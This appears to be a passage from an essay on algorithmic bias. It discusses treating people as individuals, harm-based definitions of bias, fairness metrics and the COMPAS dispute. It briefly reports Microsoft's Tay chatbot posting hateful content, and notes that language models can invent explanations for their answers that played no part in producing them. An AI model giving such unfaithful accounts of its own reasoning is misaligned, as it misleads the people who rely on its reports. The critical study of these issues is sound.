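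Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, use one case to test the main proposals about what it means to treat someone as an individual. Parker, the head of admissions at a college, glances at Muhammad's CV and throws it away because the name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, Parker treats Muhammad as an individual if, and only if, he uses all the relevant information reasonably available to him, statistical or not. Parker fails this test because he had the whole CV and used only the name.

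Under this account, a bank that bases its model on everything it could reasonably find out about its customers treats them as individuals, even if race is one of the model's features. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects that the account reduces a particular way of wronging people to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A doctor who forgets to read a test result also ignores available information, but the patient has no reason to complain of being treated as a member of a group.

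Eidelson himself thinks the wrong is a failure to respect people as autonomous beings. In the example of Parker and Muhammad, Parker ignores the fact that it is up to Muhammad whether he commits a crime. Eidelson (2013) stresses in *Treating People as Individuals* that such respect does not require anyone to give up generalizing. Munch and Knudsen reply that someone can violate a person's autonomy without overlooking their individuality, for instance by wrongfully locking them up. They propose that treating people as individuals means paying attention to their agency, that is, to what they believe, want and intend. A judgement that rests only on someone's race or sex does not do this. A record of missed payments comes closer, because it reflects at least some of the borrower's choices.

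Accounts of respect make more sense as demands on the bank or college that decides to use a model than on the model itself, which can't respect or disrespect anyone. The choice of features then matters beyond accuracy, since an institution that cares about people's agency would prefer payment records to postcodes even if both predicted equally well.

Other philosophers find the fault in the evidence. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, who gave a party at a Washington club in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Franklin was black, as were most of the club's staff but very few of its members. Her guess that he worked there had statistical support, but the statistic could not rule out that he was an exception. On one view, the moral stakes meant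 that she needed better evidence before believing it. Institutions can apply this idea to a model by requiring a higher probability before acting on a more serious prediction. That reduces the number of people they misjudge, but even at 95% they have not checked whether a particular person is an exception.

The courts sometimes insist on such a check. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, describes the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips, though the police found the drugs only on the last. The court first multiplied the amount found on that trip by eight. After a successful appeal, the prosecution estimated the total from the amounts officers had seized from other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal judge rejected this too, because the figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about Shonubi.

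Jorgensen argues that such reasoning is wrong because it violates the right to be treated as an individual, which is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. On this view, one person's crimes don't justify putting extra burdens on another, even if the two belong to the same group. The authorities may therefore use a factor to predict crime only if people can control it and the public knows that it counts. Any extra burden that people can't avoid must bring greater benefits to those same people. Jorgensen rejects two other explanations of what is wrong with the reasoning. A lack of personal detail can't be the problem, because a risk score may use a great deal of it. The state's duty to presume people law-abiding isn't a sufficient explanation either, because that presumption no longer protects a person after conviction.

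These conditions rule out most present uses of risk scores for bail and street crime, though Jorgensen thinks such tools might be acceptable against white-collar crime. Although police forces may object, Jorgensen argues that it is often good if criminals change their behaviour because they know which factors count. For example, if buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be used as an explosive, raises a person's score, publicity discourages people from buying it. The conditions suit criminal law better than other fields. Patients can't control their age, but few would object to a hospital that offers cancer screening by age, because the patients it selects benefit.

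Hinsch's defence of profiling also depends on burdens. A practice discriminates wrongly if it imposes burdens that its benefits can't justify, when everyone's interests count at least equally. Hinsch sketches an index of how fair a profile is to individuals:

fairness = β × (share of people with the trait whom it flags) − (share of people without the trait whom it flags)

The weight β should be low where false alarms do serious damage. With β = 1, the system that flagged 80 of 100 future defaulters and 90 of 900 people who would repay scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. With β = 0.5, it scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The index does not measure unequal treatment of groups, since the score would be the same if all 90 false alarms came from one small district. Hinsch adds a safeguard from Aristotle, who held that a just person makes exceptions when a general rule gives the wrong result. A bank should not act on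 a profile if it knows, or could easily find out, that the profile is wrong about a particular applicant.

Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, make a different complaint, that a model represents each person as a "statistical individual", made up of the features that place the person in a reference class and the other traits that the class makes probable. A man who once ran up overdrafts may see them as the experience that taught him to manage money, but the bank's model uses them only to predict a future default. Some of the features that models use would not appear in anyone's description of themselves. ASTA, a Danish model that is no longer in use, estimated the risk of long-term unemployment from about 50 inputs, including the longitude of a person's home, the average time of day of their meetings at the job centre, and whether they let the centre send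 them text messages.

A bank could reply that it only needs to know whether the man will repay. But the complaint does identify one way a learned pattern can be worse than a stereotype, which is that the person it counts against may find it harder to notice and dispute. An elderly customer can recognize the assumption about old people and phones and disprove it on the spot, while a job-seeker whose longitude counts against him is unlikely to suspect it and would not know how to answer if he did.

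Beeghly concludes that a failure to treat people as individuals is only part of what is wrong with stereotyping. Prejudice, harm, disrespect and lost freedom often occur together, but none is present in every case. In a review of the book, Puddifoot (2026) objects that this view gives people no way to settle a dispute when one side denies that a stereotype is disrespectful or says that its benefits outweigh the disrespect. Someone auditing a model faces at least as great a difficulty, because they need to know which of these wrongs to look for.

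### A prejudiced official and a model

A welfare official who dislikes immigrants and a model might flag immigrants' claims for checking equally often. The official intends to treat immigrants worse, even if she doesn't admit it to herself. The model has no intentions, though the people who chose its label and features may have. This difference matters for blame but makes little difference to the claimants, who wait equally long for their money.

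The model gives the same score to the same record every time, whereas the official may be more lenient at some times of day than at others. This consistency doesn't help if the pattern itself is unfair. Johnson cites a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen its applicants. The program's design followed a careful analysis of how the staff made their choices, and a 1988 report found that it unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. It applied the staff's prejudices to every applicant in the same way.

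Scale makes this worse. A claimant who meets a prejudiced official may find a fairer one at another office, but going elsewhere won't help if every office uses the same biased model. Hinsch regards scale and predictive power as the main differences between biased profiling by computer and ordinary prejudice, and expects profiling to deepen existing inequalities in many areas.

A model is, however, easier to examine and quicker to correct than an official. Investigators can run thousands of test cases through it, change one feature at a time, and compare the results. When researchers retrained the American health-care program to predict illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group nearly doubled. Hinsch therefore thinks that computer profiling may protect procedural fairness better than human discretion does. But outsiders need access to the model to check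 it, and they often don't have it. Jorgensen notes that several American police departments had confidential contracts with the data-analysis company Palantir, and that New Orleans suspended its contract in 2018 after a public backlash against the secrecy.

A claimant can also explain to an official that she missed an appointment because she was in hospital, and even a prejudiced official may accept this. If a model scores her instead and has no feature for hospital stays, her explanation changes nothing unless a person has the authority to overrule the score.

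It is usually clear that the official and her superiors must answer for her decisions. With a model, the developer can say that the agency chose how to use it, the agency can say that it relied on the developer's tests, and the caseworker can say that the computer made the decision. If a model is more like a policy than a person, the agency that adopted it should answer for it, as it would for a written rule with the same effect.

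### Direct and indirect discrimination

In European law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact, although disparate treatment usually requires proof of intention and direct discrimination does not.

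The law firms that refused to hire women discriminated directly. The standard American example of indirect discrimination is the Duke Power Company's requirement of a high-school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were necessary for the jobs. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that they were unlawful whatever the company had intended.

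Statistical discrimination can be direct discrimination even when the statistics are correct. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of a Los Angeles employer that made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that the generalization was true. But many women do not live longer than the average man, so the Court ruled against the employer, in effect upholding the women's claim to be treated as individuals.

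Learned bias is usually indirect. Developers commonly leave race and sex out of the data, apply one model to everyone, and do not intend the resulting gap. If Phelps's employer replaced the applicant's group with a postcode that predicted ability about as well, the decisions might hardly change, but the complaint would now be of indirect discrimination. Accuracy can be a defence to that complaint, although it was not one for the pension scheme, so the employer could try to justify using the postcode by showing that it predicts good work.

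There are exceptions. A model that takes sex as an input and scores women lower because of it treats them differently in the direct sense, as does a developer who picks a feature to exclude a group. In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau gives the example of a country that turns away people from mainly Muslim countries because they are likely to be Muslim. The country treats them differently because of their religion, although its rule mentions only where they come from. Moreau adds that this description does not explain why such treatment is wrong, or which traits it is wrong to use.

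### When the pattern is a sentence

The argument that models don't stereotype is least convincing for language models, because they can produce sentences like "old people are bad with computers", whereas a credit model produces a number. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and shut it down 16 hours later because it was posting praise of Hitler and insults about feminists. In Beeghly's terms, a language model can output stereotypes of whole groups as well as judgements about individuals. It can also supply the step missing from the nearest-neighbour program. If a user asks why Jan might need help with a Zoom call, the model may generalize about the elderly and apply the generalization to her.

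It is harder to tell whether the model believes the generalization, because the same model may firmly deny it when prompted differently. Many current models resemble Johnson's second colleague, who says that old people are as good with computers as anyone but still assumes that Jan needs help. GPT-4 avoided stereotypes when researchers asked about them directly, but it chose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. A model's stated reasons may not reveal what it believes either. Johnson notes that people who can't explain such a choice often invent a reason, and a language model can also generate a plausible explanation that played no part in its answer.

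For some purposes, whether the system has beliefs matters less for a language model than it did for the credit model. Beeghly's theory covers cultural stereotypes as well as those in individual minds. Cultural stereotypes can exist in books, jokes and advertisements, which have no beliefs, and they can exist in a language model's output in the same way. If a caseworker asks the model to summarize Jan's file and reads that a woman of her age will probably struggle with online forms, the caseworker may come to believe it and so stereotype Jan in the ordinary sense.

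## Defining bias by the harm it does

A harm-based definition of bias breaks the complaint of unfair treatment into parts. In its general form, a system is biased against a group if

1. it behaves systematically differently towards that group,
2. members of the group are worse off as a result, or run a greater risk of being worse off, and
3. nothing justifies the difference.

The American health-care program that predicted costs meets all three conditions, because it passed over Black patients who were as sick as white patients it selected, and lower past spending on the Black patients' care did not justify this. The hypothetical flu vaccination program meets only two, because the greater danger of flu to the old and the very young justifies making everyone else wait longer for protection.

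Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition already had roughly this form, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses a similar one for military systems. Since 1996, researchers have mainly changed the account of harm.

### Allocative and representational harm

Most researchers distinguish allocative harm from representational harm, a distinction that comes from a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford explained it the same year in a keynote at a large machine-learning conference. Allocative harm, as Gizmodo quoted the speech, occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", for example when a bank's program keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm occurs, whether or not anyone loses a resource, when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity",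 as Google Photos did when it labelled black people as gorillas.

Packt Hub's summary of the speech defines bias as "a skew that produces a type of harm", perhaps the shortest harm-based definition. Taken literally, this would make the flu programme biased, because the definition includes no condition about justification.

An allocation happens at a definite moment and is easy to count, whereas a depiction changes attitudes slowly. Crawford nevertheless placed representational harm at the root of all allocative harm, according to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018). A 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney shows how representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Searches for names that sounded black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and an employer who looked up an applicant might see one and hire someone else. But it is harder to accept that all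 allocative harm arises this way. The health-care program denied people help because of their spending records, without depicting them to anyone, although prejudice may partly explain those records.

### Harm to whom, and why

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined how clearly researchers explained the harm that worried them. They collected 146 papers on bias in language software and sorted them twice, once by the harm that motivated the work and once by the harm that the proposed technique measured or reduced. A paper could fall into several categories.

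| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Thirty papers mentioned the unfair loss of jobs, loans or other goods as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Studies of word embeddings were especially likely to cite the possible effect of stereotypes on résumé sorting as a reason to measure stereotypes, often without measuring that effect. About a third of the papers had no apparent moral motive and treated bias mainly as a performance problem.

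Researchers also used "racial bias" to describe different faults. An embedding that places African American names closer to unpleasant words may harm the people others write about, while a filter that rates tweets in African American English as more offensive harms the people who write them. Blodgett and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why.

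*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) includes a "Bias Statement" that defines biased language as language that "creates or reinforces inequitable power relations among people", harming some with dehumanizing or judgmental words and favouring others. Who is harmed depends on where the system is used and which texts it relies on. Readers can disagree with a statement like this more easily than with a bias score alone.

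### Poorer service and other kinds of harm

Suppose a speech transcription program often makes mistakes transcribing people with a certain regional accent. These speakers have to repeat themselves, and they may feel that the program is not meant for them and stop using it. Nobody has refused them anything or insulted them, so the harm is hard to classify as allocative or representational. Researchers now call it quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for people because of their identity. The face-analysis programs that misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women are another example.

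Before this category was common, researchers usually counted poorer service as a representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues did so, and Crawford listed failures of "recognition" beside stereotyping and denigration in a speech. But a transcription program can be unreliable for a group without depicting that group at all, which is a good reason to separate the two kinds of harm.

In 2023, Renee Shelby and colleagues proposed a longer list, which Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) adopted in *ECHO*. It adds interpersonal harm, such as a loss of privacy or of control over one's life, and harm to the social system, such as deeper inequality or damage to the environment. A longer list is useful where its categories require different evidence. An auditor can find allocative harm by counting refusals, and poorer service by comparing error rates, but neither method will reveal a demeaning caption.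 Interpersonal and social-system harms are less closely connected with bias. A leak of personal data, for example, may hurt everyone equally, and would count as bias only if it hurt one group more.

### Whether a depiction harms anyone

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all referred to observable behaviour, such as stereotyping, demeaning language or incitement to hatred. They think this leaves out the harm itself, which occurs in people's minds. Counting stereotyped outputs doesn't show whether anyone came to believe the stereotype, since people also reason critically and draw on their own experience. It also doesn't show whether the system worsened an inequality or only reflected it.

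A negative association can even be useful. Chien and Danks give the example of a model that represents less-educated people as less creditworthy. This association may accurately describe the economy, and a government could use it to decide who needs help. If developers removed it, some people might get loans without the support they needed to repay them.

Chien and Danks define representational harm by changes in how people think or feel about a group, including their own, that may result in harm. For example, a boy might never consider nursing, or a girl who believes girls are bad at football might play worse. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these effects, such as stress or regret about a decision. In another of Chien and Danks's examples, a bank's program wrongly rates an applicant as a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost nothing material,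 but may think less of themselves because of the rating.

A small effect on each person can add up across a large group. If a chatbot makes each of 1,000 women two percentage points less likely to apply for a certain job, about 20 fewer will apply, although no one could say which 20. Such effects are difficult to measure because a company can't ask people to complete a questionnaire after every conversation. Chien and Danks accept that researchers will often have to infer changes in people's minds from their behaviour, so their approach may rely on much of the same evidence as the definitions they criticize.

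Their account also implies that an insult does no representational harm if it changes nobody's thoughts or feelings. Many people would say that Google's label wronged black people even if everyone who saw it dismissed it as a stupid mistake. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) offers a reason for this view. Most research on fairness assumes that equality means distributing goods and burdens equally, which explains what is wrong with unfair refusals but not with demeaning labels. Kong adds a second ideal, relational equality, under which people should be able to deal with one another as equals. A label that ranks one group below others violates that ideal. How often this happens and who sees it still matter, because Kong is concerned with systems that reinforce a lasting hierarchy.

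### Two alphabetical lists

Stinson discusses two real cases that are useful for testing the general form because both use the same sorting rule. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children who were learning online to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

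The other case is an exam for a very large university mathematics course. Stinson supervised the hall for the last part of the alphabet, where all but one of the roughly 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. The hall had the same lighting, desks and spare paper as the other halls, so nobody was disadvantaged.

Both lists were skewed by race to a similar degree. In American census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Both lists are therefore biased in the neutral sense, relative to an even mix, but only the school list is biased under the harm-based definition, because the pupils lost two weeks of teaching and the boards had no reason to make those children wait rather than others. The boards could have drawn lots, or hired teachers for classes from all parts of the alphabet.

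The school boards applied one rule to everybody, so the first condition has to cover differences in results as well as in rules. Suppose a benefits office's program loses one claim in ten, whoever makes it. The program serves everyone badly, but it isn't biased as long as each group suffers the same harm. But a claimant without savings may be unable to pay the rent, while another hardly notices the delay. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) describes a similar case in medicine. A diagnostic program that gives no explanations may be a minor annoyance to most patients, but someone who has faced discrimination in health care may stop following the treatment.

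Neither system is biased if only the program's output counts, but both may be if its consequences count too. Under this broader definition, the people who run the systems must answer for inequalities they did not create. The broader definition seems better because the harm is real and an organization can often foresee it. Whether the organization should have prevented the harm is then a question of justification.

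### Worse off than what?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, which leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Writers on algorithms who define harm at all usually use his definition, according to Diberardino and colleagues. But "worse off" can mean at least three things when applied to bias.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups need extra nursing care. Before a hospital had a program to find them, its doctors chose 20 people from each group. The program selects 60 from group A and 30 from group B.

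| Comparison for group B | People it would select from group B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the program | 20 | 10 better off |
| Same treatment as group A | 60 | 30 worse off |
| What the group is owed, if the 90 places go equally by need | 45 | 15 worse off |

If the hospital compares the present with what would have happened without the program, the program has not harmed group B as a whole. On that basis, almost any unequal improvement is acceptable. Whether the program counts as harmful also depends on what else the hospital would have done. If it would otherwise have bought a rival program that found 50 people in group B, the same program would leave the group worse off, with 20 fewer people found. Philosophers have a related worry about Feinberg's account, which they call the pre-emption problem. On that account, an event that hurts someone but prevents a greater harm does not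 count as harming them, because they would have been worse off without it.

Comparing what people get with what they are owed avoids these difficulties, but it requires a theory of what people are owed. It also makes the justification condition redundant, since anyone who gets less than they are owed has suffered an unjustified loss. For most purposes, comparing the groups with each other seems the best way to apply the harm condition, because it is the easiest to measure and leaves the question of what each group is owed to the discussion of justification.

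However, a well-known weakness of comparing groups is that the hospital could close the gap by rejecting 30 people from group A who need care. Each group would then get 30 places, and the program would no longer be biased, but 30 sick people would lose their nurses and nobody would gain. Philosophers call this levelling down, a term associated with Derek Parfit's criticism of equality as an ideal.

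A defender of the harm-based definition can accept this result, because a system can be unbiased and still be bad, as in the benefits office example. Whether the original gap is justified depends on what else the hospital could do. If it could move 15 places from group A to group B, it cannot justify giving group A 60 and group B 30. If doctors have no test that detects the illness reliably in group B, it may be right to use the program while they look for one, since even group B does better with it than without it. In that case the gap is justified for now, the program is not biased, and the hospital has no reason to level down.

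Levelling down can also do representational harm. When courts held that Jackson, Mississippi, could not segregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court found no unequal treatment, because the pools were closed to everyone. Black residents had reason to see the closure as an insult, since the city apparently preferred having no pools to sharing them. A test based only on access would miss this harm.

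### Harm or the risk of harm

The general form of the definition includes a greater risk of harm because, if a system were biased only once it had harmed somebody, bias would depend partly on luck. Suppose a model wrongly refuses loans to 3% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 1% in another. In a city with 10,000 such applicants from the first group, it will make about 200 more wrongful refusals than it would at the lower rate. In a town with ten, it has a 74% chance of wrongly refusing none. It would be odd to call the model biased in the city and unbiased in the town when it treats people the same way in both.

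Risk can't include every conceivable harm, though. The German scorecard that gave men 26 fewer points than women was only a research exercise, and no one gains or loses by its scores or is likely to. It is therefore not biased in the harm-based sense, even though the gap is as large as it would be in a working system. If a bank adopted the scorecard for new customers, men would run a greater risk of refusal even before the first application, and the bank would need to justify the gap.

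A score that nobody acts on can still do harm if people see it. The approved applicant in Chien and Danks's example read the bank's rating and took it to heart. An official who reads that a claimant is "high risk" may treat the claimant with suspicion without taking any formal action. It is harder to claim that a score has no effect when more people have access to it.

### Who decides what is justified

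Most disputes about bias concern the last condition. Kong discusses a study of Uber drivers, which found that women earned less than men and attributed the gap to differences in experience, speed and where they drove. The researchers concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers discriminated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply in their textbook that each of the three factors may have an unfair cause. Women may have less experience because harassment makes them quit the platform, may drive more slowly because people judge fast women drivers more harshly, and may avoid profitable areas because they are dangerous.

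The two sides can agree on the size of the gap and what explains it, but they disagree about whether the explanation justifies it. Paying people for the trips they make is a reasonable rule, but it does not excuse a company that could reduce harassment and doesn't. As with the hospital, whether a difference is justified depends largely on what else the people in charge could have done.

*The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) proposes a procedural condition. A system can be fair only if its developers justify their standard of fairness for the setting and give the people affected a way to agree or object. Diberardino and colleagues also recommend consulting the people affected, using vaccine passports as an example. A designer who has never had reason to distrust doctors may see only a convenient app. But people from groups with a long history of medical mistreatment may avoid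 vaccination because of that history, and would then be shut out wherever the passport is required.

Consultation is better at revealing harm than at settling whether the harm is justified. The designer can learn about the distrust only by asking, but people who would feel safer with a passport are also affected and may want to keep it. Some people have become used to bad treatment and do not complain about it. Someone still has to decide, and an open procedure mainly ensures that others know the reasons and can challenge them.

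Researchers also disagree about which groups count. An insurer's model might wrongly predict that drivers of red cars have more expensive accidents. These drivers would then pay more without justification, so the model would be biased against them under the general form. Kong regards the case as mainly economic. On this view, the insurer should correct the model because better predictions save money, not because the model belongs to a lasting system that ranks owners of red cars below other people. Restricting the definition to groups defined by sensitive attributes would require deciding in advance which groups can suffer bias. It seems simpler to let the definition cover both this case and the racial one, and to treat the racial one as far more serious.

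### Wrongs without harm

Feinberg distinguished harming people from wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. Diberardino and colleagues argue that most research on algorithmic harm ignores this distinction. If an algorithm correctly identifies a worker whom a company has good reason to lay off, the layoff harms the worker without wronging them. A program that calculates the best dose of radiation for a cancer patient also harms the patient without wronging them, since even the best dose damages the body. The general form's condition about justification deals with such cases.

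The reverse is more troublesome. A job-seeker applies to two companies. Company A's algorithm rejects the applicant for belonging to a protected group, but the applicant disliked Company A and would have turned down an offer anyway. Company B offers a job, which the applicant gladly accepts. Company A has wronged the applicant without harming them, so a definition based on harm may seem to miss the injustice.

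But the definition concerns groups. Other members of this applicant's group presumably do want to work for Company A, and they miss out on a job because of the algorithm, so it is biased even if this applicant has lost nothing. The objection succeeds only if no member of the group is worse off or at greater risk. That could happen if every member had a better offer, but it must be rare, and Feinberg himself thought few wrongs are entirely harmless.

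Diberardino and colleagues go further, arguing that the health-care program also wronged the white patients who benefited from it, because it treated them unjustly too. Those patients have no obvious complaint on their own behalf, and calling them victims could draw attention away from the people who went without care. The argument is stronger for Black patients whose care the program did not affect. They relied on a hospital that would have given them less help if they had needed it, which is a reason to count the risk of harm as well as actual harm.

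The distinction between harming and wronging people also matters in practice, because someone who wrongs you usually owes you something, which is not always true of someone who harms you. Diberardino and colleagues therefore advise developers not to build a system if they can foresee that it will wrong people, and to reduce other systematic harms as far as they can. Calling a wrong just a "harm" can make a company's duty to the people it has wronged seem weaker than it is.

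### Bias that nobody has noticed

Another objection is that a definition based on harm lets developers wait until somebody gets hurt. According to the abstract of Crawford's NeurIPS speech *The Trouble with Bias*, people often discover bias only after a system has been producing unfair results in the world. Including the risk of harm in the definition answers the objection in principle, but a developer who finds no risk may not have looked for it. Developers therefore still need to measure bias in the neutral sense first.

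Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the effects cancel out. Suppose a recruitment model gives women five points more than men for a degree and five points fewer for long experience, and equal shares of men and women get interviews. Women with long experience and no degree still score five points lower than men with the same qualifications. The model is biased against these women, but comparing all women with all men would not show it.

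Ferrara's remedy is for auditors to calculate how many points each feature contributed to each applicant's score, and then train a second model to guess the applicant's sex from those contributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, the original model treats men and women differently, but this does not establish harm. A woman with both a degree and long experience gains five points and loses five, so she gets the same score she would have got as a man. Ferrara would still call this unequal treatment, but someone who defines bias by harm would have to say that the model was not biased against her. The test is most useful for showing where to look for people the model has harmed.

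### The meaning of harm

Harm may be no easier to define than bias. The philosopher Ben Bradley complains that "almost nobody bothers to say what it is", and Diberardino and colleagues find that most articles on algorithms don't define it either. People can have an interest in almost anything, including things others find unreasonable. Feinberg tried to limit the concept by separating harm from mere hurts and offences, which are unpleasant but do not set back an interest. Other philosophers reject comparative definitions. Some hold that harming people means putting them in a bad state, and others that it means depriving them of certain basic goods.

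These accounts agree about most of the cases that matter here. A sick patient who misses out on care has suffered a setback, is in a bad state and lacks a basic good. The accounts diverge most over representational harm, where one person may see an offence and another a real injury. A definition can make that disagreement more specific, though it can't remove it. People can argue about whether a page of male executives discourages girls from a career in business, which researchers can at least investigate, instead of whether an image search is biased.

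### Cause, effect and the ECHO study

An engineer looking for a fault needs to know its cause, which a definition based on harm does little to identify. The two alphabetical lists had the same cause but different effects, while different causes, such as a small sample and a bad label, can both lead to a patient being denied care. *Translation Tutorial* (Metcalf, 2019) argues for a firm distinction between bias and unfairness because the distinction makes unfairness easier to deal with. Suresh and Guttag in effect separate cause from harm by calling their seven kinds of bias sources of harm. Someone who defines bias by its harm can do the same by using another word, such as "disparity" or "skew", for the cause. Using "bias" for both is risky because a team might correct a skew in its data and assume that it has removed the harm.

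ECHO depends on this separation because it aims to predict which harms will follow from which source. Tantalaki and colleagues used five sources: representation, measurement, algorithmic, evaluation and deployment bias. "Algorithmic bias" here means design choices that cause a model to make uneven errors, and their example was a model that was too simple. They had GPT-4 write short scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring, which they then revised. In one, a model treated a woman's age as decisive in judging whether her pregnancy was risky.

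The participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and other technical subjects. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby's categories, leaving out harm to the social system. The scenarios asked about harm to the patient or job applicant, the developer, or the hospital or company. Those about patients and applicants also asked about harm to the person's social group. ChatGPT-4 also answered every scenario, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. The paper is inconsistent about the number of scenarios (40 in the design and 15 in the results), but each received about 16 answers.

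The answers depended heavily on the setting. For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common choice, or tied for it, under all five kinds of bias, with 47% to 80% of answers. For job applicants, participants often chose lost opportunities instead, with a high of 72% for evaluation bias. When asked about patients as a social group, 79% chose stereotyping for measurement bias and 63% chose the denial of people's own identity. Participants also saw harm to developers, such as losing control of a hiring system once it was in use.

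The study provides weaker evidence that each kind of bias leads to its own kinds of harm. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether participants' choices differed between the five biases more than chance would explain. The difference was clear only for patients as a social group (p = 0.001). In four other cases p was between 0.07 and 0.10, and these counted as significant only because the study used an unusually lenient threshold of 0.10. Across the five cases, the researchers then found 23 pairs of bias and harm that participants had chosen more often than expected. There were 205 possible pairs, so by a rough calculation chance alone would have produced about ten.

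Some of the 23 are also hard to interpret. Participants linked representation bias to "technology-facilitated violence" against developers, and the researchers acknowledge that people sometimes chose this harm when a scenario contained no violence. Each bias had only one scenario per setting, so a result may reflect the details of the story rather than the kind of bias. The students were also mostly guessing what would happen to people in positions they had never held. Tantalaki and colleagues therefore treat the answers as perceptions, and recommend that future studies ask people who hold those positions and have experts judge how likely and how serious each harm is. With those changes, the method could help a hospital decide which harms to look for before it buys a program, but the hospital would still need results from real patients to know whether those harms occur.

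## Measuring unequal harm between groups

To show that a system harms one group more than another, an auditor usually relies on records of whom the system flagged, who turned out to have the trait it predicts, and who belongs to which group. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) lists eleven ways to compare groups using such records, but most of the argument is about three of them.

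Selection rates are equal if the system picks the same share of each group. This measure tracks each group's total loss of jobs or loans, or its total burden of detention, whether or not individuals deserved it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for hiring and university admissions but hard to defend for predicting crime. Even a system that made no mistakes would fail the test if the groups had different base rates.

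Groups have equal error rates if they have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. This measure tracks the harm done by mistakes, such as jailing people who would not have committed a crime or overlooking patients who need care.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the share of people with a given score who have the trait equals that score. Suppose 60% of the people who score 0.6 in one group reoffend, but only 40% of those in another. A judge who takes 0.6 to mean a 60% risk in both groups will treat the second group too harshly. For yes-or-no flags, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires the same share of flags to be correct in each group.

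These measures suit allocative harm, which is easy to count, better than representational harm.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, employment, housing and other matters, but not race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where a score of 5 or more counts as a flag.

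| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (flagged) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate. Anthony Flores and colleagues added that the scores were well calibrated, and Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supports both replies.

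Both sides were right on their own measure. A judge wants to know how likely a flag is to be correct, which the last row of the table shows. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate. ProPublica made this point in its response to Northpointe, saying that the program's customers are mainly judges, but the results look very different to people wrongly classed as future criminals.

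The gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica raised its cut-off, which some critics thought too low. When it counted only scores of 8 or more, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew. Criminal records explain part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova found that adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7.

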